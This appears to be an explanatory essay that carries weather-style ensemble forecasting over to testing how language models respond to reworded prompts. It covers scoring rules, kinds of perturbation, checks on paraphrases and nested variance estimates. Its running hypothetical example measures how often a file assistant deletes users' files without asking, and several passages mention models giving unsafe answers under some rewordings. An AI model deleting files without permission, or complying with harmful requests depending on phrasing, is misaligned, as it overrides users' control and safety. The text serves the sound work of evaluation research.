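# Ensemble methods for forecasting how language models behave when their inputs change slightly

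## What an ensemble forecast is and how the idea carries over to language models

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Forecasters can be more confident when the forecasts agree than when they scatter. Weather services have used this method since the 1990s. It also suits the testing of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model may respond quite differently to a request when the wording changes slightly.

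Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 language models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and told each model to reply only yes or no. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, said yes to 24% of questions of the form "Is Luna the better choice?" and to 59% of questions of the form "Should I go with Luna?" A preference for one name cannot explain the gap, because Parikh asked about both options in every pair. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the questions differ slightly in meaning. Someone who thinks either name would do can honestly answer no to the first and yes to the second. Still, few users would expect switching from the first wording to the second to more than double the chance of a yes.

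Other researchers have used stricter pairs. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model reword test questions and kept a rewording only if other models judged it equivalent to the original. They have in mind pairs such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", though they report no failure on that one. Human annotators agreed with the filter on about 97 to 98% of the pairs they checked. The researchers then tested Qwen-3 8B, a Chinese open model, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Two answers to a question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

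Someone who asks each question in one wording and reports one number will never see this. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A smaller Qwen model scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA's own wordings, and 16.9% again when the researchers took the most common verdict across all wordings of each question. Yet the verdict had changed on 23% of the questions. The score stayed the same because the questions the model lost under rewording offset those it gained, and because a change from "incorrect" to "not attempted" does not affect accuracy.

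Some behaviours are much more sensitive to wording than others. In a test of models acting on their own over many turns, *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports that one model stated it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all of them under another. With only ten runs per wording, the 60% is rough, but a swing from none to all is unlikely to be due to chance. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests five paraphrases each of requests that a person could make for harmless or harmful reasons. On average, about a quarter of the sets received safe answers to some paraphrases and unsafe answers to others. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models across 262 paraphrased prompts. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether a behaviour is sensitive to wording without testing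 rewordings.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. The context is everything the model can use to produce the next token: the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or search results, and the tokens it has already written. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token on its list. The scores also depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training.

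Software then picks one token, adds it to the context and starts again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the token with the highest score. Otherwise it draws a token at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called the temperature. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. As the temperature falls towards 0, that chance approaches 100%, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

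An evaluation is a test that gives a model a set of prompts and scores its responses. Some evaluations count correct answers. Others measure a behaviour rate, which is the share of runs in which the model does a particular thing, such as refusing a request or agreeing with the user.

Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but the wording still matters. Faghih and colleagues found that under greedy decoding, different wordings differed in correctness in up to 16.4% of cases. Even exact reruns of one wording differed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, because the software and hardware that serve the models do not compute in exactly the same way each time.

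### How weather forecasters came to run many forecasts at once

Accounts of ensemble forecasting in weather usually begin with Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied whether systems are predictable when their present state completely determines their future. His argument concerns such a system that stays within bounds and keeps returning close to earlier states. If states that start close together always stayed close, then after one of these returns the system would closely follow its own past, and its history would roughly repeat. So a system of this kind that never settles into repetition must be unstable, and some small differences must grow.

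Lorenz concluded that two states too alike to tell apart can eventually become very different. Because measurements of the atmosphere always contain some error, a detailed forecast for the distant future may be impossible, even with perfect equations. He supported this with a simplified three-equation model of a fluid heated from below, and found that every numerical solution was unstable. The idea is now called "chaos", although, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out, the paper did not use that word.

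A single run from an imperfect starting point can mislead, so a natural response is to forecast a distribution. Edward Epstein argued in 1969 that a single run could not completely describe the atmosphere, and proposed forecasting means and variances. In 1974 Cecil Leith examined Monte Carlo forecasting, in which the forecaster draws several starting states at random, runs the forecast from each and treats the results as a sample. Leith found that this worked adequately only when the sample was representative of the states the atmosphere might be in. This condition is just as important for language models, but harder to meet.

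Ensemble forecasting had to wait until computers were powerful enough. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts in 1979 with no estimate of their uncertainty. According to ECMWF's *Ensemble weather forecasting* (2020), research on estimating it began in the 1980s, and the first ensemble forecasts were issued in 1992. The national forecasting centre in the United States started its own the same year.

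An ECMWF ensemble has one control forecast, which starts from the best available estimate of the current atmosphere, and 50 other runs, which start from slightly altered versions of that estimate. Choosing these alterations, or perturbations, takes a good deal of mathematics (singular vectors at ECMWF, bred vectors elsewhere), because arbitrary noise represents the errors that matter poorly. The members also need to differ from each other in useful ways. Lang's *Ensemble Forecasts* describes an older arrangement in which ECMWF made 25 perturbations and used each one twice, once added and once subtracted. Each of the 50 members now gets its own perturbation.

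The output is a set of 51 possible futures, and a forecaster can estimate the probability of an event by counting the futures in which it happens. If 30 of 50 members have more than a centimetre of rain tomorrow, the estimated chance of that much rain is 60%. Counting doesn't show whether that estimate is reliable. ECMWF calls a forecast reliable if events happen on 70% of all the occasions when it gives them a 70% chance.

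The altered starting points account for uncertainty about the initial state, but not for errors in the forecast model, which only approximates the atmosphere. The model cannot represent every cloud, so it uses simplified rules for what clouds do on average. ECMWF represents uncertainty about the model by randomly adjusting the effect of those rules while the forecast runs. The two kinds of uncertainty are not fully separate, because forecasters use the model to help estimate the initial state.

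The distinction has become sharper now that neural networks forecast the weather as well as the older physics-based programs do, or better. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, describe ensembles that start such a network from altered conditions as cheap but too narrow, because the network turns nearby inputs into nearly identical outputs. They altered the network instead. For each member they multiplied the weights $\mathbf{W}$ by random numbers close to 1,

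$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \mathbf{W} \odot (1 + \sigma \boldsymbol{\xi})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength (typically a few hundredths) and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With no retraining, this came fairly close to networks trained specifically to produce ensembles. But the best place to add the noise differed from network to network, so the method needs tuning each time.

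### What corresponds to what

Most parts of a weather ensemble have an obvious counterpart in the testing of a language model.

| Weather forecasting | Language models |
|---|---|
| Initial state of the atmosphere | The prompt and the rest of the context |
| Small change to the initial state | Perturbation: a small change to the prompt or context that should not change the right response |
| Control forecast | Control run: the run on the original, unchanged input |
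| Ensemble member | One run on one version of the input |
| Forecast model | The weights and the decoding settings, such as temperature |
| Lead time in hours or days | Lead time in tokens, steps or turns |
| Share of members with rain | Behaviour rate across the ensemble |
| Observation of the weather that arrives | Behaviour of the model in use |

Lead time is how far ahead a forecast reaches, and it varies widely for language models. Parikh collected yes-or-no answers, which are about as short as a response can be. The agents in *Read and Ignore* could run for 50 turns. Each turn added to the context for the next, so a small difference at the start had far longer to grow.

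Researchers already run language models on many formulations (wordings) of one request and measure how much the answers differ. The analogy with meteorology adds the idea of treating that measurement as a forecast of what users will encounter, then checking it against what they do encounter. Faghih and colleagues don't take this step. They estimate how often a model succeeds across their own formulations and leave weighting those formulations by their real-world frequency to future work.

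### Where the correspondence is weak

A weather forecaster is uncertain about the current state of the atmosphere, whereas an evaluator knows the current prompt exactly but doesn't know which prompts people will write next week. The formulations in the studies above are at best a substitute for those future prompts. Faghih and colleagues had a language model produce theirs from instructions such as "formal", "casual" or "polite", and they say that the result approximates real users' phrasings without sampling them. Real users also misspell words, leave out details and put long background stories before the question.

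Tokens are also discrete. A meteorologist can change a temperature by a thousandth of a degree, or by a thousandth of that. Lorenz did notice that a digital computer can only represent certain discrete values, but dismissed the point in practice, because the possible states vastly outnumber the steps anyone would ever compute. A prompt offers nothing so fine. The smallest possible edit swaps, adds or removes one token, and nothing about the edit guarantees a small effect. Deleting the word "not" is one edit. So is deleting a comma. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to a change of labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Whoever builds an ensemble of prompts has to judge which edits leave the right response unchanged, and that is a judgement about meaning that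 no thermometer requires. (A researcher with access to a model's internals can add tiny amounts of noise to the numbers that represent the prompt. No user can type such a prompt.)

A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance can't rerun the day to see how often it would have rained, but an evaluator can run a language model a hundred times on the same prompt. The evaluator also runs the system itself, while a meteorologist has to use an approximation of the atmosphere. This removes most of the uncertainty about the forecast model, provided that the test uses the same weights, settings, instructions and tools as the product. Adding noise to the weights, as Adamov and colleagues did, would here mostly show how a model that nobody uses behaves.

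This proviso matters because companies can update their products without changing the name. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes from a project that asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. One of the report's five criteria is whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when people ask in different ways. A change between two days could come from the wording, chance or an update, and a test on a single afternoon would miss the updates.

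### What the ensemble is a sample of

The evaluator's uncertainty comes from the variety of prompts users have yet to send, and this changes what the ensemble means. If the evaluator already had the exact prompt a user was going to send, they could run it and would have little left to forecast.

In weather forecasting, the ensemble members represent uncertainty about one true initial state, so better instruments would bring them closer together. In the language-model case, the ensemble is a sample from the thousands of different versions of a prompt that people will send. These versions are all equally real, with no single true prompt behind them, so the spread among them is not measurement error, and reading a prompt more carefully would not reduce it.

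Faghih and colleagues give a definition that makes the dependence on the population explicit. For a request $q$, a model $M$ and a fixed configuration $c$ (the instructions, tools and settings around the model), they define

$$A_q(M;c) = \Pr_{f \sim D_q}\left[\,Y(M,c,f) = 1\,\right]$$

Here $D_q$ is the distribution of reasonable formulations of the request, $f$ is one formulation drawn from it, and $Y$ equals 1 if the model does what the evaluator is looking for. The estimate is the share of successes when the model is run on a set of formulations, with every formulation counting equally. The same formula works for any behaviour an evaluator can mark as present or absent.

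The result depends on $D_q$, which nobody knows, and the cat question shows how much it can matter. Suppose that four users in five ask whether Luna is the better choice and the rest ask whether they should go with Luna. Using Claude Haiku 4.5's rates of 24% and 59%, about 31% of users would get a yes. If the proportions were reversed, 52% would, even though the model and the two wordings in the ensemble are the same. An evaluator who publishes one number is therefore making an assumption about users, even if it is unstated.

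The control run also deserves less weight for a language model than in weather forecasting. A weather service starts its control run from the best available estimate of the atmosphere's true state, so forecasters have good reason to look at it first. The original wording of a test question is just the one its author happened to choose. Faghih and colleagues found that, for the median model, the result on TruthfulQA's original wording disagreed with the majority of formulations on 15.3% of questions, sometimes succeeding where most formulations failed and sometimes the reverse. The control run is still useful as a fixed point for comparison, but there is no special reason to expect it to show how the model typically behaves.

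### The other meaning of "ensemble"

In machine learning, "ensemble" more often means several models or answers combined to do better than any one of them. A deep ensemble, for example, combines separately trained networks. A "model soup" averages the weights of several versions of a network into one. With language models, people can combine the answers to several prompts by majority vote, or have the model restate a question in several ways before it answers.

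Faghih and colleagues tried this last method on factual questions, and it raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. The gains were small, and for some models they came with a drawback. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mostly because it declined to answer much less often.

The same runs can be used to combine answers for accuracy or to forecast behaviour, but only forecasting keeps the disagreement between them. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request under three formulations and complies under two. A majority vote returns a refusal and discards the two compliant runs. A forecaster keeps them and reports a behaviour rate of 40% for compliance, which someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know.

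## Choosing the behaviour to forecast and the input changes to test

A forecast needs an event that clearly either happens or doesn't. "Rain tomorrow" is specific enough only if the forecaster states how much rain, where and by what time. Similarly, an evaluator has to turn "the assistant is careful with files" into an event they can mark 1 or 0 at the end of every run.

In an invented example, a company is about to give its office staff an assistant, built on a language model, that can read, move and delete their files. In the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), the company tells the assistant to ask before deleting any file. An evaluator wants to forecast how often it will delete one without asking. They collect 200 requests and prepare nine rewordings of each, which makes 10 versions per request including the original. They run each version 5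 times because the assistant uses a temperature above 0 and may act differently on identical input. That makes 200 × 10 × 5 = 10,000 runs, or an ensemble of 50 members for each request.

### The scoring rule

The rule might score a run 1 if the assistant removes a user's file before the user has agreed to it, and 0 otherwise. Overwriting a file should probably count as removal because it destroys the contents, but perhaps moving a file to the recycle bin shouldn't, because it is easy to undo. If the assistant writes "Shall I delete these?" and deletes the files without waiting for a reply, the run scores 1. If it crashes or refuses to touch the files, the run scores 0, but the evaluator should count such runs separately, since an assistant that never does anything would otherwise look perfectly safe. It is best to settle all this before seeing any results, when nobody can tell which choice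 would make the assistant look better.

A poor rule can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. The best-known early result on sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. On 53 tasks, they changed only the format of the prompt, such as its spacing, capital letters and separators. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that year, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. They mostly scored a model by checking which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability.

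Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring of this kind was part of the problem. They tested seven later models with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they scored the model by its answer probabilities. It fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether each answer was right.

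Much, but not all, of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the scoring. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions from six tests. The marks were the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template.

A judge model's verdicts may depend on the wording of its own prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* that rewording the judging instructions often changed the judges' scores. The file-deletion example avoids this problem because the computer's log records which files were deleted and when. Evaluators should score a behaviour from a log when they can.

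### The population of inputs

The evaluator also has to say whose requests the forecast covers. For example, the evaluator could limit it to requests to tidy, move or remove files, typed in English by this company's office staff during the first month, to this version of the assistant with this system prompt. Readers can then see that the forecast doesn't cover attackers, other languages or next year's update.

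Ideally the 200 requests are a random draw from a pilot with real staff. Rewordings are harder to get because each member of staff asks only once, so researchers usually have a language model imitate different users. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each instruction using five strategies, one of which was to change its register to legal, academic or casual.

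Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, tested six models on translation using prompts that copied the mistakes of particular groups, such as second-language speakers and people typing carelessly. Spelling mistakes did the most damage, while clumsy or simplified phrasing made little difference. But the choice among four ordinary, correctly spelled prompts mattered more than nearly all the realistic mistakes. If that holds beyond translation, an evaluator who can test nine rewordings should use most of them to try different ways of asking and only a few to test typos.

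### Kinds of input change

Each row below describes a change to one part of what the assistant reads. The last column gives the test the change must pass to count as a perturbation. In every case, asking first must still be the right response.

| What changes | Example in the file-deletion test | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Put the file names in a bulleted list | Every file name, exactly |
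| Paraphrase | "Get rid of the old drafts" becomes "Remove the old drafts" | The files meant, and no added permission |
| Option order | List the assistant's possible actions as "ask, move, delete" instead of "delete, move, ask" | The options, with no hint that the first is preferred |
| System prompt | "Ask before deleting any file" becomes "Check with the user before you delete a file" | The rule and its exceptions |
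| Distracting context | Add a paragraph about the user's holiday | Anything that bears on the files or on permission |
| User turns | The user asks an unrelated question first | No turn in which the user agrees to a deletion |
| Tool outputs | The folder listing arrives sorted by date instead of name | The files and facts listed |

Even trivial-looking changes can alter what a request means. Capitalization usually doesn't affect meaning, but on some computers "Draft" and "draft" are different files. "Go ahead and remove the old drafts" looks like a paraphrase of "Remove the old drafts", but a reasonable assistant might take "go ahead" as permission.

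Changes that pass the test can still alter the answer. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven models more than 60 million questions about whether an item belonged to a short list. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered whether the list "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" contained "East", but got it wrong when they swapped the last two suits, even though order has no bearing on the question. Such failures were rare, and the model was right 99.5% of the time.

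### Which kinds matter most

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared rewordings with changes of presentation. They gave ten models 1,530 questions in arithmetic, harder mathematics and fact-finding across documents, plus about 11,150 altered versions. Some alterations paraphrased the question or swapped in synonyms. Others reordered its sentences, changed its layout or inserted an irrelevant sentence. They measured how often the final answer differed from the model's answer to the original question.

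Rewordings might change the answer more often than presentation changes do only because they alter more of the text. Zhang and Guo therefore sorted the versions into ten bins by edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other) and compared equal numbers of rewordings and presentation changes from each bin. Rewordings still changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often, and the gap had the same direction in 64 of 68 combinations of model, test and set-up. It stayed between about 19 and 21 points when they measured the size of the change by shared words, length or distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

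The gap may not really be this large. Zhang and Guo kept an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, out of the main study as a check, and its gap averaged 1.1 points on the tasks where they expected a clear one. A different judge model, given a sample of the original judge's decisions, agreed with it only moderately and found the gap in just 20 of 36 combinations. Also, a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the rewordings, whereas fixed rules produced the presentation changes. If the small model sometimes changed a question's meaning by accident, that would inflate the measured effect of rewording but not that of presentation changes.

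The finding on timing may be more useful to an evaluator. In 1,800 runs of the eleventh model, rewording left the first action stable, but from the second step onward the model's reasoning moved further from the original run than it did after presentation changes. Similarly, the file assistant could list the folder's contents first under every formulation and diverge only afterwards, so an evaluator who compared only first actions would miss the difference.

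*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite ordering. It tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful word-level change (a category that includes typos and stray spaces) cut Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, and the most harmful paraphrase cut it by 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

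Part of the conflict probably comes from what each team counted. Zhang and Guo counted every changed answer, including changes that cancel out in an accuracy score. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier for another model to process because it removes the quirks of the original. If so, machine paraphrases would be a poor substitute for the wording of real users.

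The type of question matters as well. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about political views and values, using Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at temperature 0. For each question and each kind of change they computed

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of versions of question $i$ and $n_i(y)$ is how many of them got answer $y$. A value of 1 means that every version got the same answer. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions of opinion. Paraphrases scored 0.913 overall, but changing the order of the options brought consistency down to 0.407 (0.485 for factual questions and 0.328 for opinions).

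The option-order figure is suspiciously low. Small models from the same four families scored between 83% and 90% on ARC-Challenge in the study by Hua and colleagues, and a model can't be right that often while choosing a different option each time the order changes. Kamal and colleagues don't name exact model versions, so theirs may be weaker. The scoring rule could also be the cause. If it compares letters, it will record a changed answer when a model chooses the same option but that option's letter has moved from B to D. The broader finding, that opinions shift more than factual answers, doesn't depend on option order, because the gap has the same direction for all seven kinds of change.

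The most recent evidence on agents comes from *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). They ran ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two tests, APEX-Agents (work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (long jobs across several software tools). They altered one of four parts of each task: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the descriptions and outputs of tools. For each part, they removed information, added irrelevant information or made something false, which gave 12 altered versions of every task. Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, relative to the unaltered tasks.

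Only the irrelevant additions are perturbations in the sense used here. A user who leaves out a necessary fact has sent a different request, and the right response may be to ask for the fact. The distinction matters because missing information in the user's request was by far the most harmful change on Toolathlon, while irrelevant information was the most harmful of the three types on APEX-Agents. Each model attempted each version only once, so a single model's drop could easily be luck. The drop across all ten models on both tests is more convincing.

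An evaluator also can't assume that a large model will be steady. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive. They measured how combinations of words contribute to the answer, and most of the important contributions shifted substantially even when the answer stayed the same. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) reports the reverse for agents, with larger models less robust than smaller ones from the same family. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models tended to lose less, but they tested only ten models, so the trend could be due to chance.

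Because these results are so mixed, the evaluator would benefit from trying every row of the table on perhaps 20 requests before settling the full design. In the running example, the 10,000 runs vary only the user's wording. Changes to the system prompt or the tools should have their own ensembles, because a single average over all the changes would hide which kind causes problems.

### How large a change to make

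An evaluator can vary and measure the size of a rewording, though not by simply halving it. Schmidtová and colleagues misspelled letters at ten rates, from 0% to 40%. They also measured every altered prompt, including those with other kinds of mistakes, by character overlap and embedding similarity, so that they could compare which kind did the most harm for the same amount of change.

These scales describe the edit but predict its effect poorly. Subasic and colleagues found no useful relationship between how similar two judging prompts were and how well their scores agreed (a correlation of −0.11, which could be chance). Xu and colleagues studied edits to tools with one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description cut success by 21 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one cut it by about 5. They suggest this is because a missing tool is obvious, whereas a false description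 raises no error. The groups had only 19 to 23 cases each and contained different tasks, but the result is a reason not to assume that small edits are safe. An evaluator should record the size of each change and include a range of sizes, without expecting behaviour to change in proportion.

### Likely inputs or troublesome ones

An evaluator can choose wordings that users are likely to type, or wordings that are likely to make the model misbehave. Weather forecasters have faced a similar choice, and their methods range from adding random noise to searching for the changes that grow fastest.

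The simplest method adds random noise to the starting state $x$:

$$x' = x + s\,\sigma\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is noise that varies smoothly across the globe, $\sigma$ is how much the quantity normally varies, and $s$ sets the size.

Bred vectors use the forecast model to find changes that grow. The forecaster adds a small change $\delta_k$ to the starting state, runs the model $M$ for a few hours from both the changed and the unchanged state, and subtracts one result from the other. They shrink the difference back to a standard size, add it to the starting state and repeat:

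$$\delta_{k+1} = s\,\sigma\,\frac{M(x+\delta_k)-M(x)}{\lVert M(x+\delta_k)-M(x)\rVert}$$

Patterns that grow quickly take over after a few rounds, while the rest fade.

Singular vectors come from solving directly for the changes that grow most over a chosen period. A matrix $L$ can approximate how the model transforms very small changes over that period. The leading singular vector is the change $\delta$ that maximises $\lVert L\delta\rVert / \lVert\delta\rVert$, the factor by which the change grows.

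The extra work isn't always worthwhile. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran three AI weather models with 50-member ensembles made in four ways, using two kinds of random noise and two kinds of bred vector. They did not test singular vectors. The choice of weather model explained most of the variation in forecast accuracy, and the choice of method explained under 10%. For most quantities, however, the method explained 30 to 50% of the variation in the ensemble's spread one day ahead, an effect that faded by day ten. They also tuned the size of the noise for each method, and concluded that its size mattered more than its structure.

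It is unknown whether language models follow this pattern. If they do, the choice of perturbation would affect spread most in short tests, and many tests of language models are short. Bred vectors don't carry over directly to prompts, because you can't shrink a paraphrase to a tenth of its size and add it to the original.

The idea of searching does carry over. Sclar and colleagues built a tool, FormatSpread, that tries prompt formats on small batches of questions, updates its estimate of each format's accuracy, and runs more tests on those most likely to be the best. It then does the same for the worst. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5's accuracy with the best and worst formats differed by a median of 6.4 points and at most 56, at an average cost under $10 a task. An evaluator with access to a model's token scores could also look for prompts where the top two tokens score almost the same.

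A search can reveal that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it. Suppose nine ordinary formulations each lead the assistant to delete without asking in 2% of runs, and a search finds a tenth that does so in 80%. The average over all ten is 9.8%, but this matches the rate across users only if a tenth of them phrase the request the way the search did. The evaluator should report the result for the searched formulation separately. All ten formulations in the running example are ordinary.

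### When a rewording changes the task

A model sometimes answers a paraphrase differently because the paraphrase asks a different question, so every ensemble of paraphrases must be checked for changes in meaning.

Checks on formatting changes can be built into the way the variants are generated. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that lists the permitted separators, spacings and capitals, so every format it generates has the same words in the same roles. Paraphrases need a judgement about meaning, and researchers usually have a model make the first judgement. Faghih and colleagues added a second model to check that the original question and its paraphrase implied each other, which catches paraphrases that drop a condition. They also discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since those barely test anything. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* describes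 four separate checks on each rewrite: same meaning, same constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. These checks left 262 of 285 prompts for the comparison.

Romanou and colleagues used a looser standard that suits behaviour well. A change passes if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. Of the cases they judged, 99.8% met this standard. For the file assistant, a change passes if a careful person reading the changed prompt would still have to ask before deleting.

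Models make mistakes as judges too. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that they often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they read like riddles. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a judge model scored 50 rewritten tool-parameter descriptions and rated none as broken, although the paper itself gives "standard deviation" becoming "variance measure" as a change that can shift the meaning. (They are different quantities.)

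Checking paraphrases by hand gives a better idea of the remaining error. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), people read 50 paraphrases from each of three models and found that 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's kept the original meaning, compared with 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B. The largest model did worst, so model size would have been a poor guide to paraphrase quality.

Subasic and colleagues answer the sceptic most directly, because they gave people the same rewordings they gave the models. Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of each judging prompt. Three annotators rated how closely pairs of prompts matched in what they asked for, and the average was 76 out of 100. Five models then acted as judges on 12 datasets, for 825 combinations of model, task and wording. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa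 was 0.89 across repeated runs of one wording, but between 0.24 and 0.40 across different wordings, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. Ten people following the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

If the rewordings had required different judgements, the people should have disagreed more as well. Some of the models' disagreement may still be reasonable. One prompt uses "understandable" as the criterion for a response, while its paraphrase uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a stricter standard. A rating of 76 out of 100 also allows for real differences.

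The evaluator can estimate how many of the changed results could be due to faulty rewordings. Suppose 10% of the rewordings produce a different result from the control run, and a hand check finds that 4% of rewordings changed the task. Even if every faulty rewording is among the 10%, at least 6% of rewordings changed the result without changing the task. If 38% were faulty, as with Gemma 3 27B, faulty rewordings could account for the entire 10%. Finding no faults in a random sample of 50 is still compatible with a true fault rate of about 6%. For the file-deletion test, with 1,800 rewordings, that could mean around 100 faulty ones, so it would be worth checking a few hundred by hand and replacing those that fail.

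## Running the ensemble and separating the sources of variation

The file-deletion test is ready to run and will produce 10,000 zeros and ones. Some of the differences between them will come from wording, but several other things also vary, and the raw spread combines all these sources of variation.

| Source of variation | In the file-deletion test | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of requests | "Tidy my desktop" invites deletion more than "Rename these photos" | Compare the averages of different requests |
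| Wording | "Get rid of the old drafts" or "Remove the old drafts" | Compare versions of one request |
| Sampling | The temperature setting leads to different tokens | Repeat identical input |
| Numerical non-determinism | Rounding differs from run to run | Repeat identical input at temperature 0 |
| Environment | A folder loads slowly, or a tool returns an error | Replay saved tool outputs |
| Scorer | A judge model changes its verdict on the same run | Score the saved runs again |

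The evaluator can prevent some of this. They should restore the same files before every run, or a deletion in one run will change the next. They should also shuffle the order of the runs. If all the runs of one wording were on Monday and all the runs of another were on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an effect of wording.

### The nested design

Each request has its own ten formulations, and each formulation has its own five repeats. Statisticians call this a nested design. If the requests are a random draw from a large population, the variance of the overall deletion rate $\bar{Y}$ is

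$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{RF} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{RFK}$$

where $R$ is the number of requests (200), $F$ the formulations per request (10) and $K$ the repeats per formulation (5). The three variances on top measure how much requests differ from each other, how much formulations of one request differ, and how much identical runs differ. Extra repeats shrink only the last term, and extra formulations shrink the last two. Only extra requests shrink all three.

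Suppose that 150 of the requests never lead to a deletion, while each of the other 50 leads to a deletion in 8 of its 50 runs (16%). That makes 400 deletions in 10,000 runs, a rate of 4%. An evaluator who treats the runs as independent gets a standard error of $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 / 10{,}000}$, or 0.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 4.4%.

But the runs aren't independent. Fifty of them share each request, and if one of the fifty deletes a file, the others are more likely to. The usual remedy is to cluster by request, which here means treating each request's average as a single observation. The 200 averages are all either 0 or 16%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so the standard error is $6.9/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.49 points. The interval becomes about 3.0 to 5.0%, two and a half times as wide. For estimating the overall rate, the 10,000 runs are worth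 about 1,600 independent ones. (If some employees contributed several requests each, the evaluator should cluster by employee instead.)

The clustered interval already allows for wording and chance, because both affect each request's average. It doesn't reveal how much each contributes. Suppose that, in each of the 50 troublesome requests, all eight deletions come from just two of the ten formulations, at four runs out of five. The evaluator can find the three variances by working upwards:

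1. The variance among the five runs of a formulation, averaged over all 2,000 formulations, is 0.010. This is $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$.
2. The variance among the ten formulation rates within a request averages 0.0284. A fifth of the run variance is in there by chance, so $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$ is 0.0284 − 0.0020 = 0.0264.
3. The variance among the 200 request averages is 0.0048. A tenth of the 0.0284 is in there by chance, so $\sigma^2_{\text{request}}$ is about 0.0020.

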